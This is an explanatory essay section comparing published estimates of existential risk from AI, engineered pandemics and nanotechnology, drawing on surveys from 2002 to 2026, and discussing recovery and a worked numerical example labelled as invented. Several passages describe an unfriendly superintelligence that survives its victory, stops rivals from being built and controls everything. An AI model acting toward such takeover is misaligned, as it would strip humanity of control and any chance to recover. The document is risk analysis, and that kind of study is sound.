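Delaying AI would help most with the slow parts of defence. If AI would otherwise make pathogens easier to design within five years, a ten-year delay would give people fifteen years to install air disinfection, build vaccine factories and stockpile masks, but they would benefit only if they used that time to do so.

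## How likely each disaster is, and whether it would be final

The probability of each disaster matters to anyone deciding whether to delay AI or how many vaccine factories to build. Conference guests, professional forecasters and AI researchers have all given estimates. Nobody can check most of these for decades, so the older ones are mainly a record of what informed people believed at the time. Probability is only part of the comparison, because humanity could recover from some disasters but not others.

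### The published estimates

In 2002 Bostrom ranked eleven possible causes of sudden extinction. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, engineered organisms fifth and a nanotechnological accident sixth. Nuclear war came second, and third was the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. He meant the order as a basis for discussion and attached no percentages to it. But he thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster, one that destroys humanity or permanently cripples its potential, below 25 per cent. He did not say what period that figure covered.

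Six years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported guesses by participants at an Oxford conference on such risks. Their median guess for the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent from superintelligent AI, 5 per cent from nanotech weapons, 2 per cent from an engineered pandemic and 19 per cent from all causes together. The survey was informal and left out people who skipped a question, although some of them may have meant zero.

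In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10 per cent from AI and 3.3 per cent from engineered pandemics, out of a total risk of about one in six. His definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent worldwide dictatorship, even if most people survived it. He warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so his ranges for AI and pandemics overlap.

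The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote down their reasons and could then revise them. According to Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results, the median superforecaster saw a 2.13 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The AI experts, who numbered about thirty, put the chance at 12 per cent.

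The organisers asked about engineered pathogens only in separate surveys, without discussion, because they feared that forecasters who explained their reasoning might give somebody dangerous ideas. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results, notes that only seven biorisk experts completed the last of these surveys. They put the chance of extinction from all pathogens, natural and engineered, at about 1 per cent, more than eighty times the superforecasters' figure.

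AI researchers as a group fall between the extremes. In a large 2023 survey, their median probability for outcomes as bad as human extinction was about 5 per cent, according to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (AlexChalk, 2025).

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. It asked them to imagine two versions of 2030. If AI is still only a capable assistant, the median expert sees a 2 per cent chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work, that figure is 10 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause is 15 per cent.

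| Date | Who answered | Disaster and deadline | AI | Engineered pandemic | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | One philosopher | Sudden extinction, no deadline | 4th of 11 | 5th | 1st if deliberate, 6th if accidental |
| 2008 | Conference participants | At least a billion dead by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 10% from weapons, 1% from an accident |
| 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% | 5% from weapons, 0.5% from an accident |
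| 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | No separate figure |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Over 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% | No separate figure |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | No separate figure |
| 2022 | AI experts | Over 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | 12% | – | – |
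| 2022 | AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | – | – |
| 2022 | Seven biorisk experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | – | 1%, including natural diseases | – |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Outcomes as bad as extinction | 5% | – | – |
| 2026 | AI expert panel | Over 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | No separate figure | No separate figure |

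Nanotechnology has almost dropped out of these comparisons. It ranked first in 2002 and tied with AI in 2008, but by 2022 forecasters mentioned nanobots as something an AI might use. Opinion seems to have changed because assemblers failed to appear while AI improved quickly. Those are reasonable grounds for changing one's mind, but they don't show how large either risk is, and nobody measured the danger of nanotechnology in the meantime.

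### Why the figures cannot simply be ranked

Whether AI or nuclear weapons rank as the greater threat can depend on the definition of disaster. The superforecasters of 2022 thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4 per cent against 2.13), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38 per cent against 0.074).

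Risk estimates with different deadlines are hard to compare. A yearly rate suits a state risk such as an asteroid strike, but the danger from AI may fall almost entirely in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, moving the deadline from 2100 to 2120 adds very little risk, but if it arrives in 2110, the extra 20 years may contain nearly all the risk.

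None of the figures in the table assumes a hard takeoff. One forecaster might say 2 per cent because she thinks superintelligence has a 4 per cent chance of arriving within the forecast period and a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does. Another might reach the same figure by giving superintelligence an 80 per cent chance of arriving and a 2.5 per cent chance of killing everyone if it does. The two would strongly disagree about what to do if a takeoff began.

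After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that human-level AI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. Much of the superforecasters' optimism therefore came from doubt that such AI would arrive soon. The rapid scenario in the 2026 survey is closer to a hard takeoff but does not require one, because AI could match the best people in 2030 after several years of steady progress.

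The superforecasters have already proved too doubtful about the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions with what happened. Language models did much better than most participants expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent, while the superforecasters had given them 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. Forecasters who gave a low probability of extinction because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise it, though a person can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

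The people who answer are not a random sample either. Someone who travels to a conference on global catastrophes probably worries about them already. Williams acknowledges that the tournament recruited some of its biorisk experts through existential-risk organisations and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and that more than half of the original fourteen were graduate students. This bias is less of a concern with superforecasters, but they earned their reputation on questions about elections and economies that were settled within about a year.

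Large surveys of AI researchers reduce selection bias, but the answers still depend on how the questions are worded. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer was 5 per cent for AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. A separate group of respondents was asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Katja Grace, who leads these surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underestimate how careful the methods are. She may be right, but careful sampling cannot make up for respondents' lack of a settled opinion.

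The ranking of these risks can also depend on how forecasters classify an AI that kills people with a pathogen. Suppose engineered plagues occur in three out of a hundred possible futures, and an AI designs and releases the virus in two of those three. A forecaster who counts all three as biological disasters would rank biotechnology first, while one who counts two under AI and one under biology would rank AI first, even though both expect the same events.

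This may already have affected the tournament. The experts gave higher figures than the superforecasters for deaths from engineered pathogens, but the two groups gave fairly similar answers about the possible causes, laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that some experts may have had in mind a pathogen released by an AI, which was not among the listed causes. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same disagreement in 2026. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI. Some forecasters with high figures could hardly imagine a catastrophe without AI, while others treated war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right.

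Forecasters normally improve by finding out when they were wrong, which is hardly possible here. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that feedback is slow and that short-term events that could stand in for long-term ones are hard to find. The tournament could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant questions it rewarded people who correctly predicted other participants' answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088 per cent. The lower estimates might reflect better judgement, but superforecasters are a small group who often talk to one another, and their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters.

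Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The range between the most extreme estimates is far wider than the gap between AI and any other threat. The estimates that Hadshar collected for disaster from AI by 2120 range from 0.0005 per cent to 10 per cent, a factor of 20,000.

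Comparing answers from the same people is more reliable than comparing one group with another, since a person who exaggerates one danger may well exaggerate the rest. In most such comparisons, people rated AI as more likely than engineered disease to cause human extinction. But the 2008 conference guests thought a pandemic was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people. They evidently thought humanity was more likely to survive a pandemic than an AI disaster.

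### Whether anyone could try again

Bostrom calls a disaster "endurable" if people can recover from it or learn to cope with its effects, and "terminal" if it destroys or permanently cripples them. A terrible pandemic would probably be endurable for humanity as a whole, because a virus does not search for the people it has missed. Once the epidemic ended, survivors could rebuild and eventually attempt a safe transition again. An unfriendly superintelligence, however, would still exist after its victory and would have a reason to prevent anyone from building a rival.

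Dividing a group's probability estimate for extinction by its estimate for mass death gives a rough idea of how final it expects each disaster to be.

| Disaster | Chance of extinction given a billion deaths, 2008 conference | Chance of extinction given that a tenth of humanity dies, 2022 superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100% | 18% |
| Nanotech weapons | 50% | – |
| Engineered pandemic | 20% | 1.3% |
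| Nuclear war | 10% | 1.9% |

These percentages come from dividing one median by another, so they may not match what any individual believed. But both groups thought an AI disaster was much more likely than a pandemic to leave nobody alive. The superforecasters' figures imply it was about fourteen times as likely.

An AI disaster could also be final without causing extinction. Some participants in the tournament argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them all down. That is a good argument that some people would survive, but they could not try again at a safe transition while a superintelligence controlled everything else.

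Not every AI disaster would be final. A weak AI might crash a power grid or start a war and then be shut down. The median expert in the 2026 survey gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, but civilisation would survive most events of that size. A plague of mirror bacteria might also be final if the bacteria persisted in the environment. If replicators destroyed the biosphere, any survivors would have nowhere to recover.

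### What is known about recovery

Past recoveries are encouraging, though none followed a disaster quite like the ones considered here. After the Black Death, Europe's population took roughly two centuries to return to its former size, but its cities, universities and trade continued throughout. Hiroshima had more people in 1958 than before the war, but it recovered with help from the rest of Japan. After a global disaster, there would be no undamaged country to send food and engineers.

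Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher who examined the question in 2020, thought it exceedingly unlikely that the collapse of civilisation would lead directly to human extinction within a generation or so. One case she considered was a catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people, leaving about 800,000 scattered in many groups. They could live for a while on stored food and supplies as they learned to farm, and humanity would die out only if every group failed. She did not try to determine whether the survivors' descendants would regain modern technology.

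That could take a very long time. If a population of 800,000 grew by 1 per cent a year, which is fast for a preindustrial society, it would need more than nine centuries to reach eight billion. Fewer people than that could build computers, but making advanced chips requires a great many specialists who do not grow their own food.

Bostrom worried that survivors living in a primitive society might lack easily reached coal, oil and minerals because earlier industrial societies had used them up. William MacAskill was more hopeful about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he too wanted to leave accessible coal in the ground in case survivors needed it. However, ruined cities would be full of refined metal, and libraries would contain answers that took the first scientists centuries to find. Bostrom allowed that surviving information could make rebuilding easier.

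The evidence that humanity would survive is better than the evidence that it would fully recover. Anyone who counts every disaster short of extinction as a delay assumes that the survivors would rebuild, which nobody has been able to test.

### Whether the next attempt would go worse

A civilisation that recovered from a disaster could still go on to build an unfriendly AI. After a pandemic that left data centres intact, governments that suspected one another of releasing the disease might rush to build AI in secret, and safety researchers would find it harder to share results or persuade anyone to wait. This is a greater worry after a moderate disaster than after a nearly total one, because work on AI might resume within a few years, while people were still afraid.

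Fear could also make people careful. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey expected smaller AI disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one could happen. A plague would be a less direct lesson about AI, but it might convince governments that technology can kill on a scale they had not taken seriously.

The world wars support both views. Governments founded the League of Nations after the first, then fought a worse war twenty years later. After the second, they founded the United Nations and began a nuclear arms race, and they have so far avoided another war on that scale. These cases show that frightened governments can cooperate and arm themselves at the same time, but they aren't enough to estimate a probability.

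### A comparison in numbers

The following figures are invented. Suppose unfriendly AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and that nine out of ten such disasters kill everyone. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 20 per cent chance, kills a fifth of humanity and proves final only one time in fifty. The chance of losing everything for good is then

AI: 5% × 0.9 = 4.5%

Pandemic: 20% × 0.02 = 0.4%

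The pandemic is four times as likely, but AI is eleven times as likely to end humanity's chances.

The comparison changes if we count only expected deaths among people now alive. In a population of eight billion, the expected toll is 360 million from the final AI disasters and at least 320 million from the pandemic, or slightly more if its final cases kill everyone. The threats are about equally bad by this measure, so someone who cares only about the living has no strong reason to put AI first. The case for doing so depends on how much weight one gives to future generations. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives them very large weight, arguing that many theories of value imply that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount.

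The example so far assumes complete recovery, but suppose that living through the pandemic makes a final AI disaster more likely afterwards. A pandemic that leaves survivors occurs in 19.6 per cent of cases, so the pandemic's contribution would match the 4.5 per cent from AI only if it raised the later chance of a final AI disaster by about 21 percentage points, from 4.5 to roughly 25 per cent. If it doubled that chance to 9 per cent, the pandemic's contribution would rise from 0.4 to about 1.3 per cent, still less than a third of the contribution from AI.
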